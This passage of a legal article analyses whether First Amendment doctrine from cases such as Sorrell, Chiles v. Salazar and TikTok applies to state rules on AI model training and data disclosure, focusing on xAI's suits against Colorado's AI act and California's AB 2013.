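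Philadelphia also won on its ban on asking applicants about their salary history, even though the First Amendment covered those questions. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, had argued that this ban was content-based and speaker-based, according to its page on *The Chamber of Commerce for Greater Philadelphia v. City of Philadelphia* (2020). The Third Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, according to Gost and Hemenway in *Third Circuit Lifts Preliminary Injunction and Green Lights Philadelphia's Salary History Ordinance*. The trial judge had wanted better proof that the ban would narrow the pay gap. The appeals court thought this was too strict, because a legislature only needs to draw "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence" (quoted in Justia's *Greater Philadelphia Chamber Commerce v. City of Philadelphia* (2020)). The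 city's expert had cited, among other things, an experiment in which people rated identical applications for a laboratory job and set the starting salary almost $4,000 higher for a man than for a woman.

#### Two kinds of "use"

Philadelphia and Vermont both restricted the use of information, but only Vermont's restriction counted as a burden on speech. Vermont barred drug companies from using prescription records for marketing, so a company broke the rule in the course of persuading a doctor. An employer broke Philadelphia's reliance ban by using an applicant's old salary to set the new one. That ban did not stop the employer from knowing the old salary or commenting on it.

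A law against using information to persuade people regulates persuasion, but a law against using it to decide how to treat someone usually regulates the decision. This distinction protects much ordinary regulation, including most rules about what lenders, insurers and employers may consider. It also fits Bambauer's theory, under which the law may control what people do with knowledge.

The distinction is less helpful when the decision is itself expressive. If a city barred newspapers from using readership data to choose front-page stories, the law would regulate a decision, but one about what to publish. Training an AI model is hard to classify for a similar reason. A developer uses documents to adjust the model's parameters, which is neither a hiring decision nor a sales visit, and the adjustments affect the model's later output.

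### Setting a price and describing it

*Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017) was about a New York law on credit card surcharges. Under that law, as the National Consumer Law Center explains, a shop could charge $10.00 for cash and $10.30 for credit and advertise both prices, but it could not advertise a $10.00 price with a thirty-cent surcharge for using a card. Five businesses wanted to post their prices with a surcharge.

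The Second Circuit had thought the law regulated conduct, namely the relationship between two prices, according to Justia's *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017). All eight participating justices voted to set that ruling aside (SCOTUSblog's *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman*). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law "tells merchants nothing about the amount they are allowed to collect" and regulated only how they could communicate it (quoted by the National Constitution Center). If New York had instead fixed the price of a sandwich, delis would have had to print the new price on their menus. Roberts thought that effect on speech would be incidental because the state would be controlling what delis charged.

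Public Citizen, a consumer group, filed a brief calling the surcharge ban a price regulation that deserved only the most deferential review. Its page *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* describes a worry much like Breyer's, that businesses would use the First Amendment to undo economic regulation. The case was fairly easy because a shop could collect the same amount either way and broke the law only by how it described the price. The Supreme Court decided only that the law regulated speech, and sent the case back for the Second Circuit to consider, among other things, whether the law was a disclosure requirement that should get a more lenient test.

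Roberts's distinction gives governments a fair amount of room to regulate. A state can usually control the terms on which a company sells information, even if the company must then say something different to its customers. A law is harder to defend if it leaves the company's conduct unregulated and controls only how the company describes it.

### Who may sell a map

Michael Jones, a drone pilot in North Carolina, advertised aerial maps. The state board that regulates surveyors told him to stop because he had no surveyor's license (Robertson 2024). Jones sued, claiming a First Amendment right to "generate and disseminate information", in the words of his lawyers at the Institute for Justice. That wording is very close to the statement in Sorrell that creating and disseminating information is speech.

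In *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024), a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel ruled against Jones. According to the Carolina Journal, the judges treated the licensing law as a regulation of conduct and thought the state had a strong interest in setting rules for surveyors. DRONELIFE (2024) reported that they also reasoned the state had more leeway because Jones worked on private property.

This is much harder to accept than the Philadelphia ruling. Setting a salary communicates very little, but people buy a map to learn what is on it. The private property point adds little, because people write and sell most books on private property too. Only a year earlier, the same court had protected PETA's undercover recordings in the nonpublic parts of other people's businesses.

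North Carolina's best argument is that a licensing law tests competence regardless of what the person wants to say. A bad survey can lead a landowner to build a fence in the wrong place, and the state can reasonably try to prevent that practical harm. PETA's investigators, by contrast, faced a law that in practice punished critics. But allowing only qualified people to publish maps would still keep many accurate maps from the public. Jones's company said in its Supreme Court petition that the appeals courts disagreed about how to tell speech from conduct in licensing cases (360 Virtual Drone Services, 2024).

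The ruling is also in tension with the Tenth Circuit's decision in the Wyoming trespass case, although the two laws were quite different. Wyoming had singled out trespassers who gathered information, while North Carolina licensed a long-established profession.

### Whether *Sorrell* made the commercial speech test stricter

Once a court decides that a burden on speech is more than incidental, it must choose a test. In *Sorrell*, Kennedy called for "heightened" scrutiny without specifying a level. Lawyers for businesses saw an opportunity in this, because many more advertising rules would be at risk of being struck down if the decision had replaced the Central Hudson test with a stricter one for content-based or speaker-based laws.

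Retail Digital Network ran advertisements on screens in a hundred wine and liquor stores in Southern California. A state law barred alcohol producers and wholesalers from paying retailers to advertise their products, so companies such as Moët Hennessy would not keep buying time on the screens. California passed the law to stop big producers from gaining control over retailers, partly through illegal payoffs disguised as advertising fees. The Ninth Circuit had upheld the law in 1986.

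In January 2016 a three-judge panel decided that the 1986 ruling was no longer good law after *Sorrell*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the panel read *Sorrell* as adding a threshold inquiry to the Central Hudson test. The panel would have required heightened scrutiny for content-based limits on truthful advertising of lawful products. The Washington Legal Foundation (2016) welcomed the decision as evidence that appeals courts had taken *Sorrell* seriously.

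The Ninth Circuit then reheard the case with eleven judges and reversed its position by a vote of ten to one. In *Retail Digital Network v. Prieto* (2017), Judge Richard Paez wrote that Central Hudson had survived unchanged. He noted that Kennedy used the word "heightened" while answering Vermont's claim that its law didn't regulate speech at all, and he read it there to mean only stricter than rational-basis review. Kennedy had also cited the Cincinnati newsrack case for heightened scrutiny, though that case applied Central Hudson, and he applied Central Hudson himself when he considered Vermont's reasons. Paez added that a level between intermediate and strict scrutiny would be "inscrutable".

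Chief Judge Sidney Thomas dissented. He thought *Sorrell* required judges to determine the government's actual reason for passing a law. Under his approach, a state could not defend a law with reasons its lawyers thought of later, and it would lose if its stated reason was a pretext for suppressing a message it disliked. Such a law might still pass the ordinary *Central Hudson* test if it restricted no more speech than necessary. Thomas noted that Breyer had also read the *Sorrell* majority as suggesting a stricter standard.

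Paez has the better argument about what *Sorrell* decided, because Kennedy never chose the stricter test or said what it would involve. Paez counted the Second, Fourth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits on his side, while the Eleventh had declined to take up the question, which it called "these troubled waters". But Thomas was right that Kennedy cared a great deal about motive, so under either reading, a legislature that announces its dislike of a message runs a serious risk of having its law struck down.

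Paez thought that whether a law singles out content or speakers matters mainly when the parties dispute whether the law regulates speech at all. On this view, the burden Vermont imposed was more than incidental because its law singled out content and speakers. A state can therefore argue that *Sorrell* doesn't apply to a law that regulates some use of information evenhandedly. But singling out certain messages may turn an ordinary commercial rule into a regulation of speech.

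### TikTok's data

In *TikTok*, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, after listing three kinds of law that can lead to First Amendment scrutiny. The first directly regulates expressive conduct, and the second regulates conduct that has an expressive element. The third regulates a non-expressive activity but disproportionately burdens people engaged in protected expression, as Minnesota's tax on ink and paper did. TikTok's argument fit the third kind best, but the Court thought it mattered that the law concerned a foreign adversary's control and that several causal steps separated the law from the burden on speech.

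Choosing the level of scrutiny was easier. The Court called Congress's aim of keeping Americans' data from China "decidedly content agnostic". The government's second reason, preventing China from secretly changing what users saw, was more troublesome. The Court did not decide whether that reason was about content, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law just to protect the data.

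The dispute over TikTok's recommendation algorithm bears on AI more directly than the rest of the case. The law would have barred TikTok from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm even after a sale. The challengers argued that this restriction could not be about data. The government answered that ByteDance trained the algorithm on user data and had refused to stop sending Americans' data to China for that purpose. The Court accepted this explanation and upheld a restriction that affected how a company trained a system for choosing speech, because the aim was to control where personal data went. However, the case involved national security, which a state law about training would not.

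The unsigned opinion never cites *Sorrell*. If the justices thought that any limit on gathering information was a limit on speech, they would have had little reason to hesitate over whether the First Amendment applied. Their hesitation is only weak evidence that they rejected that view, since the law forced a sale rather than banning data collection directly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied because TikTok compiles and curates videos, not because it collects data. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral and observed that "covert content manipulation" can be another name for editorial discretion. He still voted to uphold the law because he found the government's interest in protecting the data compelling.

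### Talk therapy and the limits of the word "conduct"

Two later rulings support different answers. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court considered a Texas law that made pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The law applied only to sites with certain content, which would normally mean strict scrutiny. But six justices thought Texas could keep the material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental, so they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

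*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) helps challengers more. Kaley Chiles is a licensed Colorado counselor who works only by talking with her clients. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. The lower courts called this a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech incidentally, and applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1.

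Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said it doesn't matter that a law mostly regulates conduct if the state applies it to someone who is only speaking. His example was Paul Cohen, whom California had prosecuted for disturbing the peace. People usually disturb the peace through conduct such as brawling, but Cohen had worn a jacket with a crude message about the draft.

Gorsuch then described two situations in which a burden on speech is incidental to regulating conduct. In the first, a law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as when someone offers contraband for sale. In the second, a law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as a ban on outdoor fires might, an example he took from *Sorrell*. Colorado's law fit neither description, and it even let unlicensed life coaches give the advice it forbade Chiles to give.

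A state can no longer win by calling words a treatment or a service, and to that extent NetChoice, the technology trade group, was right to announce that the government's "labeling game" was over. But Gorsuch emphasized that Chiles only spoke, and Philadelphia's reliance ban would survive under his reasoning because setting a salary is not speech. The two situations he described also both involve laws that restrict speech or expressive conduct. They don't cover a law that regulates a non-expressive activity and so makes later speech harder, which is the question the Court left open in *TikTok*.

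The North Carolina mapping decision looks more vulnerable, because Jones's business consisted largely of taking pictures and giving customers information. North Carolina could reply that Gorsuch distinguished rules about a professional's qualifications, which are traditional, from rules about their opinions. The Supreme Court refused to hear Jones's appeal three weeks after *Chiles*, according to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*. The refusal left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

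Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that single out a subject without taking sides, as many AI safety rules would. She thought such laws might deserve a less demanding test in health care, where regulators can hardly avoid referring to what people say, if there was no realistic danger that officials were suppressing ideas. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought a state should not lose its power to regulate a harmful treatment when the provider delivers it in words.

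### Four questions for telling the difference

The cases suggest four questions to ask about a law that burdens information. No court has adopted them as a test, and their answers sometimes support different conclusions.

1. **What act triggers liability?** This question usually matters most. New York's merchants broke the law by describing a price, and Philadelphia's employers broke the reliance ban by setting one. After *Chiles*, a judge should look at what the challenger actually does, even if most people break the law in some other way.
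2. **Does the law turn on subject, message or speaker?** If it does, the burden is less likely to be incidental. But the law may still survive, as Philadelphia's ban on asking about pay did. And an evenhanded law can still regulate speech, as Oregon's recording law did.
3. **Does the law's aim depend on keeping people from information?** The reliance ban could work even if every employer knew every applicant's old salary. The TikTok law could not work unless it kept data from China, and it survived anyway. So it helps to ask what the government fears. Congress was afraid of blackmail and espionage, which is quite different from being afraid that someone will make a convincing argument.
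4. **Does the law apply equally to businesses that do not communicate?** A newspaper has to pay the minimum wage just as a car wash does, and the Ninth Circuit treated Seattle's minimum wage law as an economic regulation that did not target speech. This question is the least reliable by itself. New York's surcharge law applied to hair salons, but it still regulated what they said.

Vermont's ban on using prescription records for marketing does badly on all four. A drug company broke it by promoting a drug. The ban applied to one kind of message from one group of speakers. It was meant to make detailers less persuasive by leaving them less informed, and it didn't affect companies that weren't promoting anything. The ban on disclosing records for marketing has nearly the same problems, because whether a pharmacy could share a record depended on what the recipient planned to say with it.

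The ban on sales is a closer case. A pharmacy violated it by selling records, which looks more like an ordinary commercial act. Vermont's lawyers offered a broader reading at oral argument, under which the ban also covered buyers who had no wish to market drugs. If Vermont had passed only that ban, with fewer exceptions and without its findings about one-sided marketing, it would have had a fairly good argument on the second question. The third question would still have been a problem, because the ban worked by keeping buyers from learning what doctors prescribed.

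Suppose Vermont had instead barred insurers from using a doctor's prescribing history to set the price of malpractice insurance. That law would also restrict the "use" of the same records. But an insurer would break it through the premium it charged, and the law could work without anyone knowing or saying less. A court would probably treat it like Philadelphia's reliance ban, and could do so without deciding whether the records themselves were speech.

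## Rules on how a model is trained

It is hard to say in advance whether a rule about training a model regulates speech, because training is neither clearly conduct, like a hiring decision, nor clearly speech, like a sales pitch. Developers have two arguments that such a rule does regulate speech. One relies on the statement in *Sorrell* about information as speech. The other is about editorial judgment and draws on cases about parades, video games and social media feeds. The two arguments protect different things, though they are easy to confuse.

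### The argument from information

The argument has four steps:

1. Training data are information, and information is speech.
2. Training creates new information in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. When the model answers a question, it disseminates that information.
4. A rule on training therefore burdens speech, and the First Amendment applies.

The first step is mostly true, but it proves little, because it doesn't show that everything a company does with a document is speech. Books, articles and forum posts are more plainly speech than the prescription records in *Sorrell* were. But they are other people's speech, and a developer copies most of them into a computer without anyone there reading them. The law already limits what people may do with one another's writing. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court held that ordinary copyright rules need no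 separate First Amendment review, partly because they leave facts and ideas free for everyone to use. A ban on training with certain facts couldn't be defended on that ground, so the first step does help against some data rules.

For the second step, a developer can point to how training works. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about seeing the Golden Gate Bridge on a trip to San Francisco. If the model predicts "Jose" after "San", training adjusts the weights to make "Francisco" more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the weights reflect, in xAI's words, "the information gleaned from the training corpus".

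So training creates information in the ordinary sense. But the courts that protected the creation of information mostly did so for people who made a record to show to others, such as PETA's investigators. Clearview's faceprints, which like model weights are numbers computed from public material, received only limited protection. A developer may publish its weights, but people download them mainly to run the model.

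*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, is probably the closest precedent on publishing model weights. The Second Circuit held that the program was speech because programmers can read code. It still upheld an order against posting the program online, because the order targeted the program's function and not the information it conveyed. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than the program did, because no person writes them and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them.

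#### Whose speech is the output?

The third step looks strongest, because people do read what a chatbot writes. xAI argues that a conversation with Grok is indistinguishable "in form and function" from one between people, and that readers have a right to the answers even if the machine has no right to give them. It relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. Those authors were people, however, so *Lamont* doesn't quite settle whether the same right applies when there is no human author.

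Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Sunstein thinks the question is open. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it should, mostly because of users' rights to listen and to speak with the model's help. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He reasoned that developers build these systems to be able to produce almost any statement, including many that no one at the company has thought of or would endorse, so an answer is no more the developer's expression than a child's remark is a parent's. Salib allows some protection for reading and using the output, but less than for speech.

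In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

Salib's argument is convincing for a pasta recipe or a few lines of code, but less so when a company has deliberately trained its model to take a position. Whether a training rule burdens speech also depends on the theory of First Amendment protection. If the First Amendment protects output only for the sake of readers, a training rule burdens speech only when it changes what readers can get. If the developer is speaking through the model, interfering with training could itself be a burden.

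Some model output has no human reader, such as a credit score that another program uses to reject a loan, or a command that moves a file. These outputs look more like decisions and acts than speech, but they are hard to distinguish from an essay under the information argument because all of them count as information.

#### From a burden to coverage

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Even a newspaper must pay the minimum wage, and *TikTok* did not decide when a rule's effect on speakers is enough to bring closer review. A developer therefore needs a further reason for that review, such as evidence that the state chose the rule because of what the model would tell people. That evidence would let it use the ink comparison from *Sorrell*. If no further reason were needed, *Sorrell*'s statement that information is speech would turn even a rule about a data center's power supply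 into a speech law.

### The argument from editorial judgment

xAI did not make the information argument in Colorado. Its complaint runs to 75 pages and never cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. The only *Sorrell* in it is the one about mercury lamps, which xAI cites as an example of a purely factual disclosure. The company relies instead on three other Supreme Court cases:

- *Hurley* (1995), in which Massachusetts could not make the organizers of a Boston parade include a gay and lesbian group.
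- *Brown* (2011), the California video game case.
- *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove or rank posts.

The choice makes sense because *Sorrell* concerned commercial data, and Kennedy could decide it under the commercial speech test. xAI can use the other three cases to describe itself as something like a publisher, which makes strict scrutiny much more likely.

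One of xAI's examples shows how the two arguments differ. Suppose a model's training text leaves it with a link of 0.6 between the Denver player Nikola Jokić and "basketball", and a link of 0.3 for Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. Asked for the best player, the model names Jokić. A developer from Oklahoma City could then train it on chosen examples until the second link reached 0.9 and the answer changed. (The example is simplified, as xAI acknowledges. A real model doesn't keep one number for each pair of names.)

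The 0.6 is information from the text, and nobody at the company picked it. The 0.9 is a fan's opinion. The information argument covers both numbers. The editorial argument easily covers the 0.9, but it covers the 0.6 only if choosing the training text was itself expressive.

#### Is every choice expressive?

xAI claims that "every choice" it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act. Its own account of the process supports a narrower claim.

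Selecting training data can be an editorial choice, but it isn't always one. xAI explains that developers want varied, high-quality text because models trained on narrow data perform poorly. That is an engineering reason, like a carmaker's reason for choosing a grade of steel. But xAI also describes Chinese companies that remove politically sensitive material before training, and that choice plainly concerns what the model will tell people.

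Fine-tuning is a much better example. Engineers write or approve example answers, so they have to decide what counts as a good answer to a contested question. xAI asks whether a model should answer a question about climate change and wildfires with evidence alone or with a politically correct narrative. That framing is loaded, but someone does have to choose how the model should answer. Developers also write rubrics for the people who rank a model's answers, and one company may reward blunt candor while another penalizes insensitivity.

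System prompts and guardrails come even closer to ordinary editing. Grok 4.1's system prompt included an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. A guardrail may scan an answer and block directions for making a bomb, roughly as a platform removes a post. But a company can change a system prompt or an output filter without retraining the model. These examples therefore show that developers make editorial choices, but not that a rule confined to training would interfere with those choices.

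xAI also argues that differences between models prove that their makers hold different values. Sometimes they do. The Chinese model DeepSeek refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or gives the government's line, and that is no accident. Another of xAI's examples is weaker. A blogger told four chatbots that the gas station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get gas for the car. Only Grok answered "drive", and xAI infers that the other three had an environmental bias. It seems at least as likely that they missed the point of the question. If an error can pass for a viewpoint, then a difference in output isn't good evidence of an editorial choice.

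#### How far *Moody* goes

In *Moody*, Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts under its own standards. A state may not override those choices to get a mix of views it prefers. Fine-tuning is reasonably comparable, since in both cases a company writes standards and uses software to apply them to large amounts of text.

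Grok's users, however, never see its training data, whereas Facebook's users see the posts that its rules let through and an anthology's readers see what the editor selected. A developer's selection of data affects the model's answers only indirectly and often unpredictably. The *Moody* majority also did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to work out what is hateful. That question is harder still when the model writes the text itself.

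*Hurley* addresses part of this concern. The Court protected the parade's organizers even though they were not very selective and had no single message. xAI can therefore argue that it need not have approved each answer in advance. But the organizers did at least decide which groups would march.

The editorial argument is the better of the two for challenging rules about a model's values, style or opinions, but it does little to help a developer challenge a rule on securing weights or running safety tests.

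### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers to take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination by "high-risk" systems, but it did not prescribe a model's outputs. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone, such as one about a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Discrimination included unintended but unlawful differences in impact between groups. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000.

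The act applied to Grok because people use it for such decisions. Employers can have it screen résumés, and mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting. To show what retraining would involve, xAI cited researchers who proposed balancing the sentence "he worked as an engineer" with "she worked as an engineer". The company said such changes would force it to abandon its "maximally truth-seeking" design and promote Colorado's views about fairness.

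The most persuasive part of this argument is that Grok is a general-purpose model. xAI's business products and its public chatbot run on the same system. If xAI retrained Grok to rank job applicants differently, it might also change what Grok tells a student who asks about the causes of pay gaps. An employer obeying Philadelphia's reliance ban didn't face this problem, because it could change how it set salaries without changing what it could say about them.

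Colorado had several possible answers. The duty covered risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so a developer had some control over its exposure. xAI's consumer terms already forbid customers to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions, though its business terms don't expressly forbid this. xAI could also have offered employers a separately tuned version. One of the possible fixes xAI itself listed, rewriting the system prompt, involves no retraining. xAI could fairly reply that giving up a market to keep its message is still a burden, and that a separate version would cost money. But those burdens look more incidental than an order to change Grok's opinions.

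#### Content and viewpoint

xAI's next claim was that the act singled out content. It noted that a developer owed the duty for systems used in hiring or lending but not for those used in protein folding or computer coding. This mixes up a subject of conversation with a kind of decision. A chatbot could discuss housing policy all day without triggering the duty, which depended on whether someone used its output to decide about an actual tenant.

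The viewpoint claim was harder to dismiss. The act exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado therefore forbade only the kind of unequal impact it disapproved of. The exemption favors one policy, and it gave xAI an equal protection claim as well as a speech claim. But it concerned whom a business may seek out, not what anyone may say about diversity. Vermont's exceptions were more closely linked to speech, because they let people use records to deliver messages the state liked.

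The two laws also differ in their legislative findings. Vermont's findings helped to defeat its law, while xAI complained that Colorado's act had none and so identified no real problem. The lack of findings would make it harder for a state to pass strict scrutiny, but it also left xAI without the kind of evidence that had decided *Sorrell*.

A judge might reasonably have ruled differently for different products. A company that sells a program for scoring tenants would have a weak speech claim, since the program's output is mostly a decision. xAI's claim about a chatbot was stronger, especially if Colorado had required changes to the model itself.

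### Repeal before a ruling

The federal government sided with xAI. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department moved to intervene in xAI's suit, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. A December 2025 executive order had set up a task force in the department to challenge state AI laws, and had singled out the Colorado act, saying it might force AI models to "produce false results". Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed the act "with reservations", and its attorney general, Philip Weiser, whom xAI was suing, had called it "really problematic".

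Three days after the department's motion, the court granted the joint request for a pause. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the duty of care, the mandatory risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The new act applies when software uses personal data to help make an important decision about someone. Businesses that use such software must tell people they are using it and explain adverse outcomes (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Developers must give those businesses documentation (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026).

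Those remaining duties raise questions about compelled speech, but they don't obviously require anyone to train a model differently. The National Law Review concludes that many of xAI's claims are now moot, meaning a court no longer has a live dispute to decide. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says only that some or all of them may be moot.

The suit was still pending in early October, and enforcement was suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). No ruling on the claim that training is expressive had been reported. The April order called for xAI to file a new motion or an amended complaint, if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado issued final rules or replaced the law, Bloomberg Law reported. Colorado passed the replacement in May, but the rules under it were still an interim draft at a hearing on October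 26, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

xAI brought another free speech case in July 2026, against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, and legislators had passed the ban by a combined vote of 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal judge refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* summarizes the decision. xAI has appealed. That law concerns what a tool can generate. A developer might comply by training its model differently, but it might also just block the images, so even a full ruling on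 the ban may not say much about training.

### Four sample rules

No court has ruled on training itself, so the best guide is the four questions from the cases about conduct. The table applies them to four rules a legislature might write.

| Rule | What act breaks it? | Does it turn on subject, message or speaker? | Does it work by keeping people from information? | Does it treat businesses that don't communicate the same way? |
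|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on medical records without the patient's consent | Using a record in training | Subject of the records, but no message | Partly | Yes, for example a hospital's scheduling model |
| Developers above a computing threshold must protect weights from theft | Poor security | Only by size | Only thieves | Yes, for example a bank's fraud model |
| Developers must filter weapons-related material out of training data | Leaving the material in | Subject, but no side in a debate | Largely | Yes on paper, though it mainly affects general-purpose models |
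| Developers must retrain a model until its answers on a topic change | The model's answers | Message | Yes | No |

#### Medical records

A court might well find that the First Amendment applies to the first rule, because a model can find patterns in records that no doctor has noticed. Bambauer would object to the loss of that knowledge. But the rule would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because it protects patients whether a model will praise or criticize a drug, and it leaves the developer free to train on published medical research. The legislature would need to write any exceptions carefully, since letting universities train on the records while barring drug companies would repeat Vermont's mistake.

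#### Security above a threshold

The security duty is the easiest of the four to defend. Nobody has a right to steal a company's weights, and securing them doesn't change any answer the model gives. A challenger might compare the computing threshold to Minnesota's tax on ink, which fell only on large publications. The state would reply that models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and so more dangerous if stolen. If ordinary rational-basis review applied, the state wouldn't need to prove that the threshold was perfect.

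The duty would be quite different if it also barred developers from voluntarily publishing weights. xAI, for example, openly released its first model in March 2024. A ban on such releases would restrict dissemination, so the developer could cite *Sorrell* and *Corley* to argue that the First Amendment applies, although *Corley* would also help the state argue for intermediate scrutiny.

#### Weapons-related material

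The third rule is harder because it selects documents by subject and is meant to make some answers unavailable. The state could say that it is worried about what the model can do, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment for someone with no training. A library book can't do that, but much of the model's help would still reach the user as words. The First Amendment seems likely to apply, and a court might use strict scrutiny.

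The dispute would then be about fit. A filter that removed most of virology would greatly hinder vaccine researchers. Developers would say that they can block dangerous answers instead, with the same kind of guardrail that xAI describes for bomb-making instructions. This argument is good for a model kept on the company's own servers but much weaker for a downloadable model, because a user can remove the guardrail. A rule limited to the most dangerous material, with access for vetted researchers, would have a decent chance of being upheld.

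#### Changing the answers

Suppose a state required developers to retrain any model that doubts whether gun bans reduce murder rates. According to xAI, when one research group asked several chatbots whether such bans had ever done so, Grok was among the few to disagree that they had. The state's rule would penalize the company for the content of the model's answer. *Hurley* and *Moody* would both apply, and the state would almost certainly lose. It could regulate more freely if it were stopping speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as fraud or defamation.

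This rule most resembles Vermont's law, because in both the state interferes with how someone prepares to speak so that an audience will hear less of a message the state dislikes. It is worse than Vermont's law, which never told detailers what to say. The weapons filter also withholds an input, as Vermont's law did, but the state's reason isn't that readers might find one side of a debate persuasive.

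A law even closer to the one struck down in *Sorrell* would bar developers from using prescription records to train models that promote brand-name drugs, while letting universities use the same records to train models that promote generics. A challenger could win under *Sorrell* without proving that training is speech, because the promotion would be speech and the state would have favored one group of promoters over the other.

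## Duties to publish facts about training data

Vermont's law in *Sorrell* kept willing sellers from passing information to willing buyers. California's AB 2013 instead requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, though they would rather keep the details private.

*Sorrell* still helps a developer with the first step of a challenge, which is showing that the First Amendment applies. If facts are speech, a law that makes a company state facts compels it to speak. A state could hardly argue that a summary of a dataset is a commodity rather than speech. But developers don't need *Sorrell*'s statement that information is speech, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Hurley*, the Boston parade case, that the right to stay silent covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". California doesn't contest that the required summaries are speech. Its attorney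 general, Rob Bonta, calls them "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

*Sorrell* is little help in choosing a test for disclosure duties. Vermont's law didn't require anyone to say anything, so the Court had no reason to decide how closely judges should review a compelled disclosure. As in the dispute over New York City's customer-data law, the test has to come from other cases.

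### Whether informed listeners favor disclosure

A state can also quote *Sorrell* against the developer. Kennedy wrote that a government can't justify keeping truthful information from people by fearing they will make bad decisions with it. One of xAI's main arguments against AB 2013 is similar to the one he rejected. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI said that ordinary consumers are "in no position to assess" whether a dataset is comprehensive enough. Kennedy's limit on governments doesn't stop a company from saying this, but the argument is awkward under a doctrine that protects commercial speech largely for the audience's benefit.

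The law professor Robert Post has developed this idea furthest. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, quotes his view that requiring fuller commercial disclosures tends "to advance, rather than to contradict, pertinent constitutional values". California also has a practical reason to require disclosure. Kennedy wrote that Vermont could pay for its own campaign to change doctors' minds, but California can't publish its own account of a dataset it has never seen.

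The doctors in *Sorrell* were hearing from people who wanted to talk to them, and a right to hear willing speakers doesn't include a right to force others to speak. The interest in informed listeners is a good reason to apply a lenient test to disclosure laws, but not to exempt them from the First Amendment. It also sets no obvious limit on what those laws could require, since customers can nearly always use more information.

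### What AB 2013 requires

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. Popular AI notes that the act has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that people can download. The act covers systems released since January 1, 2022. A developer must also post a summary of its training data when an update, such as retraining, materially changes what a system does or how well it performs.

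The act exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defense systems available only to a federal entity.

Everyone else must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets on their own website. The legislature didn't define that phrase, and xAI complains that it can't tell whether the state wants 100 words or 100 pages. The summary must cover twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. The act sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. As of early 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor brought an enforcement action, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

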